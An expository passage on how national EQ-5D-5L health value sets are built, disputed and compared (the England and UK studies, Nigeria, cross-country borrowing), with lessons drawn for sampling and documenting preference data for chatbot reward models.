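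Other researchers have used broader groups. Roudijk, Janssen and Olsen (2022) distinguished Asian, Eastern European and Western patterns among value sets in *How Do EQ-5D-5L Value Sets Differ?*, according to Pinheiro and colleagues. The Western sets gave most weight to pain and to anxiety or depression, while the Asian sets gave more to physical functioning. Łaszewska and colleagues (2022) instead grouped countries by culture, language, health systems and social conditions into English-speaking, Nordic, Central-Western, Southern and Eastern European groups. The five data-driven clusters only partly match either scheme.

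Groups defined in advance have a practical advantage, because anyone can check whether Greece is in Southern Europe. Clustering can't place Greece until someone has measured its preferences, and 14 of the 27 EU countries had no value set to include. Clustering also treats each country as a single point, which hides the variation within it.

Clustering individual respondents avoids that last problem but makes the groups harder to interpret. An algorithm might find a cluster of people who always pick the shorter reply. The cluster may predict their choices well, but its members don't know they belong to it, and a developer can't recruit more of them without testing people first. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether such a cluster reappears when the data are resampled, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it adds anything to simpler descriptions such as age. They also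 want people to confirm any label researchers give the cluster. The "Poland and Romania" grouping fails the resampling check, so developers shouldn't build a reward model for it.

### Small groups and overlapping groups

National averages hide a lot, but dividing the population more finely soon leaves too few respondents in each group. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, a random sample of 1,200 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The margin would be about 10 points for the 100 Scots in the UK study and about 17 for the 33 people from Northern Ireland. The study's actual task was harder than a yes-or-no question because each person valued only 10 of the 102 health states. Most states therefore received about eight valuations from Scotland and three from Northern Ireland.

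Dividing a sample by combinations of characteristics shrinks the groups even faster. The UK study used four nations, three age bands, two sexes, two ethnic categories and three bands of neighborhood deprivation, which make 144 combinations with an average of about eight people in each. Rowen and colleagues set quotas for age and sex together, but for ethnicity and deprivation only across the whole sample. A sample built this way can have the right number of people over 65 and the right number who aren't White, but hardly anyone over 65 who isn't White.

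Large surveys can also include too few people from some groups. Of the 7,776 Scottish adults whose answers Cheng and Li analyzed, 16 were Black. Cheng and Li published that count but withheld the health scores of every group with fewer than 30 people, because the estimates would have been too unstable. A developer could likewise refuse to offer a reward model for a group that small. Pulling a small group's estimate towards the overall average makes it more stable, but the estimate then partly describes people outside the group.

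Overlapping groups cause a different problem. When groups don't overlap and together cover everyone, the population average is the sum of each group's result multiplied by its share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani point out that this method fails when people belong to more than one group. Suppose that of 100 people, 50 are women and 20 are over 65, with 10 older women in both groups. If 90% of the older women and 50% of everyone else prefer reply X, the true overall share is 54%. The share is 58% among women and 70% among people over 65. Averaging those two figures, weighted by group size, gives 61%, because the older women count twice and the younger men don't count at all.

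The older women's preferences also can't be worked out from the two group figures. Those figures would still be 58% and 70% if older women and older men were both at 70% and younger women were at 55%. A developer who trains one reward model for women and another for older people therefore can't combine them into a model for older women without comparisons from older women or an explicit assumption about how age and sex interact.

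Splitting the population into groups that don't overlap, here older women, younger women, older men and younger men, avoids double counting. But it again leaves too few respondents in each group, so the number of groups has to be a compromise. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting how many people are in each group and comparing estimates from the finer and coarser groups on the same questions. If older women answer like everyone else on nearly all prompts, separating them mostly adds noise.

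### What a definition has to state

The purpose of a model determines which population boundary makes sense. A chatbot for patients of the health service in Wales should reflect the preferences of people who use that service, including those in care homes. A writing assistant sold to anyone who reads Welsh has a different population, which includes readers in Patagonia.

The definition has to specify who counts, precisely enough that two recruiters would make the same decision about the same person. It needs a rule on residence or citizenship, a minimum age, and a decision about people in prisons, hospitals and care homes. It should also include the interview languages and recruitment method, since both can exclude people who are otherwise eligible. Cheng and Li call their results "general-population reference values" and avoid "nationally representative" because their respondents came from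 commercial online panels. They weighted the sample to match Scotland's age and sex distribution, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences.

The date when preferences are collected also matters. NICE gives demographic change as one reason why its previous value set, from the 1990s, may no longer reflect the general population. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), the interviews for the new set took place between January and September 2023. People who turned 18 in 2026 were too young to take part, as was everyone who will turn 18 while NICE is still using the set.

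Finally, the definition should say how the respondents were weighted and which subgroups are large enough to report separately. For the UK study, it might read, "The respondents were adults living in the United Kingdom in 2023. They were interviewed in English or Welsh, mostly by video, in proportion to the populations of the four nations. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland each had too few respondents to support a separate value set."

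## Measuring a country's valuations: how a health value set is made

Researchers write each EQ-5D-5L health state as a five-digit code giving the levels of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, in that order. The code 11111 means no problems, 21111 means slight problems with mobility only, and 55555 means the worst level of everything. An older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has only three levels per dimension and 243 states.

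The EuroQol Group, an international network of researchers, developed the questionnaire. It also wrote the EuroQol Valuation Technology (EQ-VT), a standard procedure for valuing the five-level version. The procedure covers which health states to ask about, the interview software and the checks on interviewers. Each country's researchers still decide how to recruit people and which statistical model to fit.

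### Picking the states

In the standard procedure, respondents collectively value 86 of the 3,125 states. The designers chose 55555 and the five mildest states directly, and used a simulation to choose the other 80. A program drew 80 states at random, assumed a value for each, fitted a statistical model to those values, and compared the model's predictions with the assumed values. It repeated this until the differences were small. The designers then made ten blocks of ten states, with each block containing 55555, one mild state and eight others.

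Each respondent values one block of states, so a sample of 1,000 people gives about 100 valuations for most states. Devlin and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 100 valuations gave a standard error of 0.01 for the average value of a mild state and 0.06 for a poor one.

Asking about less than 3% of the states is enough if the effects of different problems add up. *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L* (Fiebig, 2019), a report written to advise NICE, explains why using a questionnaire with two dimensions and two levels, and therefore four states. The values of three states determine the fourth if the effects add up, but if having both problems is better or worse than the sum of the two, researchers have to ask about the fourth state as well. Fiebig thought that problems at the worst level probably interact, because other studies had found that the first such problem lowers a state's value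 a lot and further ones lower it less. Researchers who ask about only 86 states may be unable to detect these interactions.

### Finding the people

Devlin and colleagues drew addresses at random for the England study and did not replace people who declined. Just under half of those invited took part. People under 30 made up 11% of the sample but 21% of the population, and 41% of the sample were men. The researchers adjusted for age in their model.

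The newer UK study used quotas instead. Rowen and colleagues planned to find volunteers through letters, Facebook adverts and word of mouth, and to pay each £50. Quotas make the sample match the population better on the characteristics they cover. But people who answer an advert may differ from those who ignore it, and this kind of recruitment doesn't produce a response rate.

Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues (2026) combined random selection with quotas to choose participants for Nigeria's first value set, described in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*. They held 1,200 face-to-face interviews in late 2024. They drew two states at random from each of the country's six zones, then ten small areas in each state from the national statistics bureau's master list for surveys. In each area, interviewers listed the households, drew ten, and looked for one person in each who fitted quotas for age,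 sex and education. The final sample was close to the population even on characteristics without quotas. For example, 28.5% were Hausa, compared with 30% of adults nationally.

The researchers left areas affected by Boko Haram, banditry or separatist unrest off the list. They also interviewed only in English and Hausa, the only two languages with a Nigerian version of the questionnaire. People who spoke only Yoruba or Igbo, the languages of two of the country's three largest ethnic groups, therefore couldn't take part.

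### Trading years of life

The interview starts with questions about the respondent's own health, then a practice example about living with a wheelchair. For each health state after that, the respondent compares two lives on a screen, both ending in death. Life B is ten years in that state, and Life A is a shorter time in full health. The software changes the length of Life A until the respondent says that the two lives are about the same.

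Suppose the respondent considers seven years of Life A as good as ten years in the health state. They would give up three of ten years to avoid the state, so its value is 7/10 = 0.7. If they wouldn't give up any time, the value is 1. If they are indifferent between ten years in the state and dying now, it is 0.

Some people would rather die now than live for ten years in a very bad state. They prefer even a Life A of zero years to Life B, so the first task can't measure how bad they think the state is. The software then adds ten years of full health to the start of both lives. Life B becomes ten years of full health followed by ten years in the state, and the respondent again shortens Life A, which is all in full health. A respondent who is indifferent when Life A lasts four years has given up six healthy years to avoid ten in the state, so the state's value is (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. The lowest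 possible value is −1, for someone who gives up all ten healthy years.

This method is called the composite time trade-off because it joins two tasks. Answers move in steps of half a year, which allows 41 values from −1 to 1. The procedure uses one interviewer for each respondent because earlier trials had shown that people couldn't do time trade-offs properly in groups or alone online (*Introducing the composite time trade-off*, 2013).

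After respondents value ten health states, newer versions of the software show them the ranking their answers imply and prompt them to identify any values they would reconsider. Respondents can't replace these values, but researchers can drop them.

### Choosing between two states

Many studies add a simpler task, the discrete choice experiment. The respondent sees two health states, with no mention of how long they last, and says which is better. Each respondent compared seven pairs in the England study and twelve in the Nigerian one.

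Analysts often fit these choices with the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model, so they learn only about differences between states. Devlin and colleagues used each task separately to estimate how much one extra level of each problem matters. For pain, the estimate was 0.081 from the time trade-off and 0.412 from the paired choices. For mobility, the estimates were 0.055 and 0.332. Both tasks put pain first and anxiety or depression second, but the paired-choice estimates were four to six times as large. The size of those estimates depends on how consistently people choose, so they would all have shrunk if respondents had paid less attention, even if everyone still thought pain was just as bad.

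The choices don't show where being dead falls on this scale, so multiplying the numbers by years of life would be meaningless. Researchers must first anchor the numbers, which means rescaling them to fit a value set's two fixed points. One solution is a hybrid model, which assumes that the same valuations lie behind both tasks and estimates a conversion between the two scales. The time trade-off then supplies the anchors, while the paired choices add information about which problems matter most. Fiebig instead suggests giving each state in a pair a duration. Someone who picks three years in a mild state over eight years in a severe one has given up five years of life for better health.

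Paired choices are also hard to check. The designers of the England study left out every pair in which one state was at least as good as the other on all five dimensions, since the right answer would have been obvious. Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020) point out in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* that respondents who couldn't make logical comparisons would therefore go unnoticed.

### Checking the interviews and dropping answers

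EuroQol's current quality checks mainly assess the interviewer. An interview is flagged if the interviewer didn't explain the worse-than-dead task, spent under three minutes on the wheelchair example, or completed the ten real valuations in under five minutes. It is also flagged if the respondent valued 55555 at least 0.5 higher than the state they valued lowest. In the UK study, an interviewer with flags on 40% or more of their interviews would lose all their data and be retrained. A second failure would remove them from the study. In Nigeria, only eight interviews were flagged.

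Deciding when a respondent's answers are bad enough to drop is harder. Rowen and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed standard for this, and that some inconsistency is normal because people learn the task as they go and then get tired. Their plan therefore kept inconsistent answers and dropped only the values that respondents said they would reconsider, plus the data from failed interviewers. Nigerian respondents flagged 392 of their own answers, or 3.3%, for reconsideration.

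The England study applied stricter standards to respondents but looser ones to interviewers. It removed 23 people who gave all ten states the same value and 61 who valued 55555 no lower than the mildest state they saw, leaving 912. Devlin and colleagues also reinterpreted many of the remaining answers. For example, 150 people had given more than one state a value of 0. The researchers assumed these people were unwilling to go below 0, so they treated the zeros as "0 or lower".

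### From ten answers each to 3,125 values

The usual model starts at 1 for full health and subtracts a penalty for each problem. Each of the five dimensions has four levels worse than "no problems", so the model estimates 20 penalties. A Tobit model with random effects addresses two problems that simple averaging would cause.

The Tobit part handles the floor at −1. Suppose three people's real values for a state are −0.6, −1.0 and −1.7, with an average of −1.1. The third person can only record −1, so the recorded average is −0.87, which makes the state look better than these people think it is. A Tobit model treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower" and estimates how far below −1 such answers would probably have gone. This is why the lowest value in Uganda's value set is −1.116, even though respondents couldn't record anything below −1.

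The random effects account for each person giving ten answers. Someone who hates the idea of giving up any life will value all ten states highly, so their answers are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The model gives each person their own upward or downward shift, which applies to all their answers, and assumes these shifts follow a bell curve across the population.

The published result is a short table of penalties that anyone can use to calculate the value of a health state. The table below shows the calculation for state 23245 with the penalties from England and Nigeria. The Nigerian researchers used a hybrid model with an extra penalty of 0.009 for having any problem.

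| Problem in state 23245 | Penalty, England | Penalty, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem at all | none | 0.009 |
| Slight problems with mobility | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Moderate problems with self-care | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| Slight problems with usual activities | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| Severe pain or discomfort | 0.276 | 0.288 |
| Extreme anxiety or depression | 0.289 | 0.365 |
| Total | 0.753 | 0.805 |
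| Value (1 minus the total) | 0.247 | 0.195 |

The two countries' values for this state are close, and most of the gap comes from extreme anxiety or depression. Their values for 55555 are much further apart, at −0.285 in England and −0.733 in Nigeria. Some of that difference may reflect different preferences, but the studies also used different versions of the interview and different models.

### Why NICE refused the England value set

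Britain's three-level value set dates from the 1990s and gives about a third of its health states negative values, meaning worse than dead, which is an unusually high share. Devlin and colleagues interviewed people for the five-level England set in 2012 and 2013, and published it online in 2017 and in print in 2018. Only 5% of its states have negative values. Switching to the England set would have changed which treatments looked cost-effective, so the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent review from Hernandez Alava and colleagues, who obtained the raw data and the code.

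They found that 54% of respondents had trouble deciding when the two lives were equal. Between 52% and 94% gave at least one problematic answer, depending on which answers are counted as problematic. Oddly, people who said the task was difficult gave fewer such answers. The reviewers attributed this to people who found the task easy because they weren't trying.

The statistical model also had flaws. It assumed three hidden groups of respondents who agreed on the relative importance of different health problems but differed in how far down the scale their values went. Different combinations of penalties and group factors fitted the data equally well, so the data couldn't determine which was right. The estimation program takes many random steps until its results settle, but they still hadn't settled after 60,000 steps. The reviewers concluded that the value set was not good enough for decisions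 about health care.

The England team rejected most of this. In *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*, van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020) replied that many of the "problematic" answers could be real preferences. Someone who cares a lot about staying alive might value 55555 at 0.8, which leaves only five possible values for every state at least as good. Such a person will probably give some states the same value, and the reviewers counted these ties as inconsistencies. When van Hout and colleagues counted only cases where a worse state got a higher value, 57% of people had at least one, compared with 75% in the 1990s study. Nobody had ever formally reviewed the 1990s value set, which NICE would have to go on using.

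They seem to be right about ties, but their defense of the values for mild states is weaker. The England model treated answers of 1 as "1 or higher", and the reviewers warned that this would make mild states look too good, since nothing is better than full health. The reply compares the model's values with the answers for the five mildest states and finds no support for the criticism. But all five values are between 0.05 and 0.08 above the average answer. The England team could respond that the average is too low, because mistakes near the top of the scale can only go downwards. Fiebig sided with the reviewers on this point.

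The two sides also disagreed about whether the model's instability mattered. Van Hout and colleagues had obtained similar values from several other models, so they thought the instability made little practical difference. Fiebig replied that small differences in the penalties can produce large differences in a value set. He also questioned the need for hidden groups when the aim was a single set of average values, since simpler models often predict new cases better. Still, he noted that nobody had shown that the bad answers biased the results, and he advised collecting new data.

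NICE cited the review and the reports of four outside experts, including Fiebig, when it decided not to use the value set. In its *Position statement*, NICE told companies to convert five-level answers into three-level ones and score them with the 1990s values. By then, EuroQol had found serious data problems in several early studies, paused work on new value sets for a year and revised its procedure.

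### The second attempt

In 2019 NICE announced a new study, which EuroQol would fund, and expected the analysis to be finished by mid-2021. The interviews didn't take place until 2023. Rowen and colleagues published their plan that year, with a table listing each criticism of the England study and how they would address it.

They added 16 states to the standard 86, because evidence from a larger Indian study suggested that extra states improve a model's predictions more than extra valuations of the same states. About 13 interviewers would do the work that 48 had done in England, and each would first complete at least ten pilot interviews. Every respondent would practice both versions of the time trade-off. The study's steering group also dropped the paired choices after the criticism of the hybrid model. Fiebig would have kept them, arguing that answers to two kinds of question can be checked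 against each other.

The steering group had to approve the data after the pilot and again after about 20%, 40% and 60% of the interviews before work could continue. A separate quality control team would examine the raw data each time and check the final analysis. EuroQol paid for the study, and not everyone overseeing it was an outsider. Mark Oppe, who chaired the quality control team, was the lead author of the paper that introduced the EQ-VT procedure. But the steering group also included Charles Manski, who had written one of the four expert reports on the England value set.

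Rowen and colleagues also decided in advance how they would choose among four candidate models. They set four tests, and if the tests disagreed, the earlier one would decide. The first test was whether worse health always got a lower value, the second was how many penalties were statistically significant, the third was standard measures of fit, and the fourth was the average size of the prediction errors. If a worse level came out as better than the level above it, they would merge the two and fit the model again.

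*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,102 of the 1,200 interviews were by video and 98 in person. The chosen model was a Tobit with random effects. Like the other candidates, it could not handle every feature of the data. For instance, people disagree more about severe states than about mild ones, and the plan had a separate model for that.

In *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, the worst state, 55555, has a value of −0.567. That is far below England's −0.285 but close to the −0.594 for the worst state in the 1990s set, although Van Hout and colleagues had thought a new value set was unlikely to reproduce the features of the old one. Preferences may have changed between 2013 and 2023. The first version of the interview also probably discouraged people from using the worse-than-dead task, since the share of negative values in England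 depended partly on the interviewer. NICE adopted the UK set more than 13 years after the England interviews.

### How much the analyst decides

The analyst makes some decisions, such as which quotas to set, before the first interview. The Nigerian study had a quota for education, while the UK plan used neighborhood deprivation. Neither had a quota for employment, which mattered in the Jordanian study.

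The effect of later decisions is easier to measure, because Yusuf and colleagues fitted 34 models and published the penalties for eight of them. Adding up the penalties for 55555 shows how much its value depends on the model. Using only the time trade-off, dropping the answers flagged as doubtful makes little difference, lowering the value from −0.647 to −0.658. Adding the paired choices lowers it to −0.733, the published figure. Removing the small penalty for having any problem at all lowers it again, to −0.898.

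The researchers had a good reason to reject that last model, since it gave slight problems with mobility a higher value than no problems. Choosing the hybrid over the time trade-off model was more a matter of judgment. Both gave sensible orderings, and the time trade-off model came slightly closer to the average answers for the 86 states, with a typical error of 0.062 compared with 0.065 for the hybrid. But the hybrid also had to fit the paired choices, which put it at a disadvantage. The Nigerian researchers preferred a hybrid partly because it uses all the data. The UK team would have had to reject it because their plan ruled out paired choices.

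Yusuf and colleagues also had to decide whether to combine the Hausa and English interviews. The 174 people interviewed in Hausa gave significantly smaller penalties than the English group to four of the 20 problems, including severe pain and being unable to walk about. The researchers kept a single value set because the Hausa group was small and differed from the English group in other ways, and because a few of 20 comparisons may look significant by chance. That was reasonable, but it means the published values mostly reflect interviews in English.

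### What reward-model developers usually lack

Developers of reward models make the same kinds of decisions but usually document them less. The England and Nigerian studies each drew people or places from a list, called a sampling frame, so readers can see who had no chance of being chosen. The people who compare chatbot replies often come from a contractor or an online platform. Unless the developer describes who was registered there and how many declined to take part, readers cannot tell how the participants differ from the population. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues is an exception.

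Independent checks on the data are also rare. A developer could give outsiders the raw comparisons once the first 20% have been collected, along with who made each one and how long it took, and let them stop the collection if something looked wrong. It would help to include a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a good reply and the same reply with its second half missing. The England study included no such pairs among its paired choices, and the reviewers couldn't tell who had been paying attention.

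Before training, a developer can with little effort write down which candidate models to compare, which unseen comparisons to test them on, and which result decides if the tests disagree. Without these preset criteria, it is easy to train a dozen models and find a reason to prefer the one whose answers the developer likes. This matters more for a reward model than for a value set, because anyone can read a value set's 20 penalties and notice if one looks wrong, but nobody can do that with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

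## Deciding whether a population needs its own valuation

Britain's new value set took about seven years from announcement to publication, and a full valuation study usually needs at least a thousand interviews. Countries that haven't done one have to borrow another country's values, which matters only if the borrowed values lead to different decisions than the country's own values would. Researchers can check this without new interviews by scoring the same patients with several countries' value sets.

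### The same patients under different value sets

*Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* (Schouten, Frederix and colleagues, 2026) compared value sets using data from two trials. In one, 357 people with metastatic breast cancer in five European countries and Australia received either a nine-month exercise program or usual care. In the other, 1,360 people with kidney failure in eight European countries received either standard dialysis or hemodiafiltration, another way of cleaning the blood. The researchers converted all the patients' EQ-5D-5L answers into QALYs using each participating country's value set in turn, then using the value set of each patient's own country. The patients' answers and survival stayed the same, so only the value sets could change the results.

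The breast cancer patients averaged 0.555 QALYs on Dutch values and 0.647 on Polish values, out of a possible 0.75 for nine months in full health. The choice of values also changed how the six countries ranked. On German values, the Dutch patients ranked second and the Polish patients fifth, but on their own countries' values, the Polish patients ranked first and the Dutch last. Comparisons of health between countries should therefore use one value set for all of them, because otherwise differences in valuation will look like differences in health.

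A funding decision depends more on how much a treatment adds than on these averages. In the kidney trial, hemodiafiltration cost €2,385 more per patient, and the QALYs gained for that money depended on the value set.

| Values used | Average QALYs per patient | QALYs gained from hemodiafiltration | Extra cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 1.348 | 0.058 | €41,121 |
| German | 1.471 | 0.057 | €41,842 |
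| French | 1.535 | 0.052 | €45,865 |
| UK, 1990s | 1.287 | 0.049 | €48,673 |
| Each patient's own country | 1.459 | 0.047 | €50,745 |
| Romanian | 1.537 | 0.045 | €53,000 |

The Romanian values gave the highest average and the smallest gain, while the Dutch values gave a low average and the largest gain. The gain depends on which problems the treatment relieves and how much weight each public gives them, so a country can't tell from the averages whether it is safe to borrow another country's values. If a health service paid up to €50,000 per QALY, the treatment would cost too much under Romanian values but not under any other single country's. It would also narrowly exceed the limit if each patient's health were valued using their own country's values, partly because Romania supplied the most patients.

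These are point estimates with a lot of uncertainty around them. The researchers resampled the patients at random thousands of times to estimate the probability that each treatment was worth its cost. Switching value sets changed that probability by at most 11.1 percentage points in the kidney trial, at a limit of €40,000 per QALY, and 8.3 points in the breast cancer trial, at €80,000. The conclusion of the breast cancer trial stayed the same because, on average, the exercise program saved a little money and gained QALYs under every value set.

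Chance added more uncertainty to the kidney result than the choice of value set did. With the German value set, the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.012 to 0.102 QALYs, while switching value sets changed the gain by 0.013. A larger trial would narrow the confidence interval but would not change the difference between value sets. The value set did, however, matter more than some routine statistical choices. In the breast cancer trial, switching value sets changed the gain in health, measured per year alive, by about 0.013, while switching methods for filling in missing answers changed it by about 0.004.

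The researchers also used a simulation to extend the kidney results over the patients' lifetimes. In the simulation, the choice of value set changed the probability by up to 20.1 points, or up to 9.1 points without the UK's 1990s values. Multinational trials have often used those values because they came first. Schouten and colleagues advise against this because the UK values give much lower averages than other countries' values.

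Both trials are fairly easy tests of borrowing. The countries involved have similar value sets, and value sets disagree most about severe illness, which few of these patients had. Schouten and colleagues cite a Swedish study of people with rheumatoid arthritis who started in worse health and improved a lot. Treatment gained them 0.06 QALYs in a year on US values and 0.09 on UK values.

### Different numbers or different preferences

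Two publics may want the same things even when their value sets lead to different decisions. Gerlinger, Bamber and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the EQ-5D-5L utility index based on value sets of different countries*, compared the value sets of Canada, England, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Uruguay. For each of the 3,125 health states, they subtracted the lowest value from the highest. The median gap was large, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as 0.260 in the results and 0.315 in the discussion.

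The widest gap was for state 44444 (severe problems on every dimension), which is worth −0.289 on Dutch values and 0.353 on Uruguayan ones. The two sets of values can also rank states differently. A person who moves from 44444 to 55511 no longer has any pain or anxiety, but can no longer walk, wash or do their usual activities. This change is a gain of 0.679 on the Dutch values and a loss of 0.169 on the Uruguayan ones.

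Sampling error must account for some of this. The highest of six estimates is always above the lowest, even if all six publics agree. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.06, which is roughly what 100 valuations of a poor state give, six identical populations would show an average gap of about 0.15. That leaves a good part of the median gap unexplained. Gerlinger and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between countries, but they treated the 3,125 values in a value set as separate measurements, when all of them are calculated from a short list of penalties.

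Differences in method are harder to exclude. One of the six is the England value set that NICE rejected. Gerlinger and colleagues mention study settings, culture and health systems as possible causes, and their effects can't be separated by comparing published value sets.

The method and date of a valuation can matter a lot, even within one country. In the kidney trial, a year alive was worth 0.673 on average using the UK's 1990s values and 0.753 using its new ones. That difference of 0.080 is larger than the difference between the results using the new UK values and those using the values of any of the other seven countries.

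Yang, Purba and colleagues (2022), in *Do health preferences differ among Asian populations*, isolated preferences better by using paired choices from 11 Asian valuation studies that shared the same 196 pairs of health states and the same interview software. Each study had at least 1,000 people. They fitted the same model to each study's data, then compared the studies two at a time. On average, 9.3 of the 20 penalties differed significantly between two studies, when chance alone would produce about one.

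The count of 9.3 probably overstates how much preferences differ. Inconsistent choices shrink such penalties, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties are not directly comparable across studies. Malaysia and Singapore differed on the most penalties, 16. But Singapore's penalties for the worst level of each problem were all 29% to 40% smaller than Malaysia's, as they would be if Singaporeans had much the same priorities and chose less consistently.

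Yang and colleagues also calculated each dimension's share of the total weight, which removes most of this effect. Malaysia and Singapore then look fairly similar. Mobility gets 25% of the weight in Malaysia and 29% in Singapore, and pain gets 23% and 19%. Vietnam and Indonesia still differ a lot. Pain gets 29% in Vietnam and 15% in Indonesia, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

The common procedure rules out different tasks and models as the cause, and interviewers have little influence on paired choices. Sampling differences remain a possible cause, since China's study recruited in metropolitan areas and only some countries had quotas for ethnicity. Translation could also matter. Yang and colleagues cite a study in Singapore in which people's interpretation of labels such as "moderate" varied with the language of the survey. A real difference in preferences is still the most likely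 explanation for a gap as wide as the one between Vietnam and Indonesia. The evidence for a real difference is much weaker when the gap is typical of two published value sets.

### When values go out of date

A country that keeps its old health values is in effect using the preferences of its past population. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) calculated NICE's figures for how the new UK values would affect 39 past decisions. They converted the health values in each decision's economic model to the new values and reran the model. The conversion relied on a survey in which 50,000 people had filled in both the three-level and the five-level questionnaire. With the new values, the median cost per QALY was 12% lower for cancer medicines and 59% higher for non-cancer medicines that don't extend life.

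The 12% fall comes from 17 decisions and the 59% rise from 11. Under the new values, the medicines in those 11 decisions provided a median of 37% fewer QALYs for the same money, which raises the cost per QALY by 59% (1 / 0.63 = 1.59). Results were mixed for the remaining 11 decisions, which covered medicines that extend life in conditions other than cancer, but the cost per QALY fell in seven of them.

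The old data may no longer reflect how British people think about health, as Cooper argues for NICE in *Better data for better decisions*. But we can't infer this from the 39 decisions, because the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model all changed along with the respondents. For example, the 1990s model subtracts an extra 0.269 from any state with at least one extreme problem, which covers 211 of the 243 three-level states. The old values therefore add a large amount to the measured benefit of a treatment that relieves a patient's only extreme problem, and some of that addition may come from the model.

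Measuring a change in preferences requires repeating the old study on new people. Roudijk and Jonker did something close to this in the Netherlands when they produced a new value set for the three-level questionnaire after 20 years. NICE cites their work among studies from other countries that found substantial changes over time. Britain has no such repeat, so nobody knows how much of the 59% comes from changed preferences. Better methods would be reason enough to replace the old values even if preferences hadn't changed.

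*NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) gives the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry's (ABPI) response to NICE adopting the new values in August 2026. The ABPI and NICE disagree about the consequences. The ABPI reviewed 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines or have their access restricted. NICE had argued in April that the 59% figure came from a small sample and that modest price cuts could offset much of the effect.

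The price cut a company would need to make depends on what the medicine replaces. The extra cost of the medicine has to fall by 37% to cancel a 59% rise. If the medicine costs £1,000 and replaces one that costs £900, the extra cost is £100, and a price cut of £37 is enough. If it replaces nothing, the company has to cut the whole price by 37%. NICE says its confidential price data point to little harm, but outsiders can't check this.

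In April NICE also proposed to use the new values only for evaluations that start after the change, and not to reopen old decisions just because the values changed. This saves a lot of work, but for some years two medicines for the same illness may be approved using different value sets.

### One set of values for everyone

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health each country loses to each illness and injury. Its disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead, the reverse of the scale in a value set. The study uses the same weights for every country, so blindness counts as the same loss in Peru as in the United States. Separate national weights could make one country look healthier merely because its people minded blindness less.

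The main evidence for common weights comes from Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. They surveyed about 14,000 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,000 online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

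This is good evidence that people in very different places rank health problems in a similar order, but weaker evidence that they share the same values. Each survey was part of the pool it was compared with, which raises the correlation. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would be high for Malaysia and Singapore, where one set of penalties is roughly a scaled-down version of the other. The questions that fixed the scale between 0 and 1 appeared only in the online survey. Asking people who is healthier also differs from asking which life they would rather have.

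Regional value sets are a compromise between national values and universal ones. Trials often recruit too few patients in each country to analyze countries separately, so a single European set would be convenient. Schouten and colleagues cite several proposals, the earliest from 2003, but few researchers use them. They also cite evidence in favor of a European set from a study by Oppong and colleagues of patients with coughs and chest infections in seven countries, in which the choice between European, national and UK values made little difference to the results.

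The case for a regional value set is stronger for some regions than for others. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier comparison of Canada, England, the Netherlands and Spain found that pain and anxiety together carried about as much weight in each country as mobility, self-care and usual activities together. None of the 11 Asian populations fitted this pattern, and they differed among themselves, so Yang and colleagues advise against a single value set for Asia. Their results don't rule out shared sets for smaller groups of populations. Taiwan differed from Malaysia on only two of the 20 penalties and from Hong Kong on three, and all three ranked the five dimensions in the same order.

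The main objection to a regional value set is that each country makes its own spending decisions. A national health service has to compare a new medicine with everything else it could buy, which it has valued using national values. The European Union now assesses the clinical evidence on new treatments jointly, but leaves economic evaluation to its member states. Shared values seem right for comparing health between countries, but when a country is deciding how to spend its own money, they are mostly a substitute for national values that nobody has measured yet.

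### A rule for borrowing

A developer who wants a reward model for a new population can collect comparisons from that population or reuse a model trained on another. Reusing a model introduces an error equal to the difference between the two populations' preferences, while collecting new comparisons introduces sampling error, which shrinks as more people take part.

Take a single pair of replies, and suppose that opinion in the new population is about evenly split. The standard error from asking n people is √(0.25/n). Borrowing is more accurate on average if the difference between the populations, d, is smaller than this, so the two options break even when n = 0.25/d². With a difference of 10 percentage points, asking more than 25 people beats borrowing. With a difference of 3 points, it takes more than 278. (This assumes that the lending population's share is known exactly, and a reward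 model learns from many pairs at once, so the real numbers will differ.)

The developer needs a pilot to estimate d. A few hundred people from the new population could judge pairs that the lending population has already judged. Ideally, some new respondents from the lending population would judge the same pairs at the same time, with the same instructions and recruitment. Otherwise a change of method or date could be mistaken for a difference in preferences, as it could with the two UK value sets.

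A difference in preferences also has to change the chatbot's behavior to justify a separate valuation. Suppose 90% of one population and 80% of the other prefer reply X. After training with the settings from the earlier example about loss, a chatbot would give X practically every time to both populations. If the shares were 52% and 48%, the same training would produce X about 83% of the time for the first population and 17% for the second. A 4-point difference can therefore affect a chatbot's behavior more than a 10-point difference. The smaller difference is also harder to detect, since it would take a sample of about 1,200 people from each population for it to be just statistically significant.

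But a reversal may do little harm when preferences are almost evenly split. If 52 people in a hundred prefer one reply and 48 the other, the wrong choice disappoints only four more people than the right one. Similarly, in the kidney trial, the choice of value set changed the verdict only when the cost per QALY was already close to the limit. Such errors become serious when the people on one side care much more, or when the question is whether someone should see a doctor.

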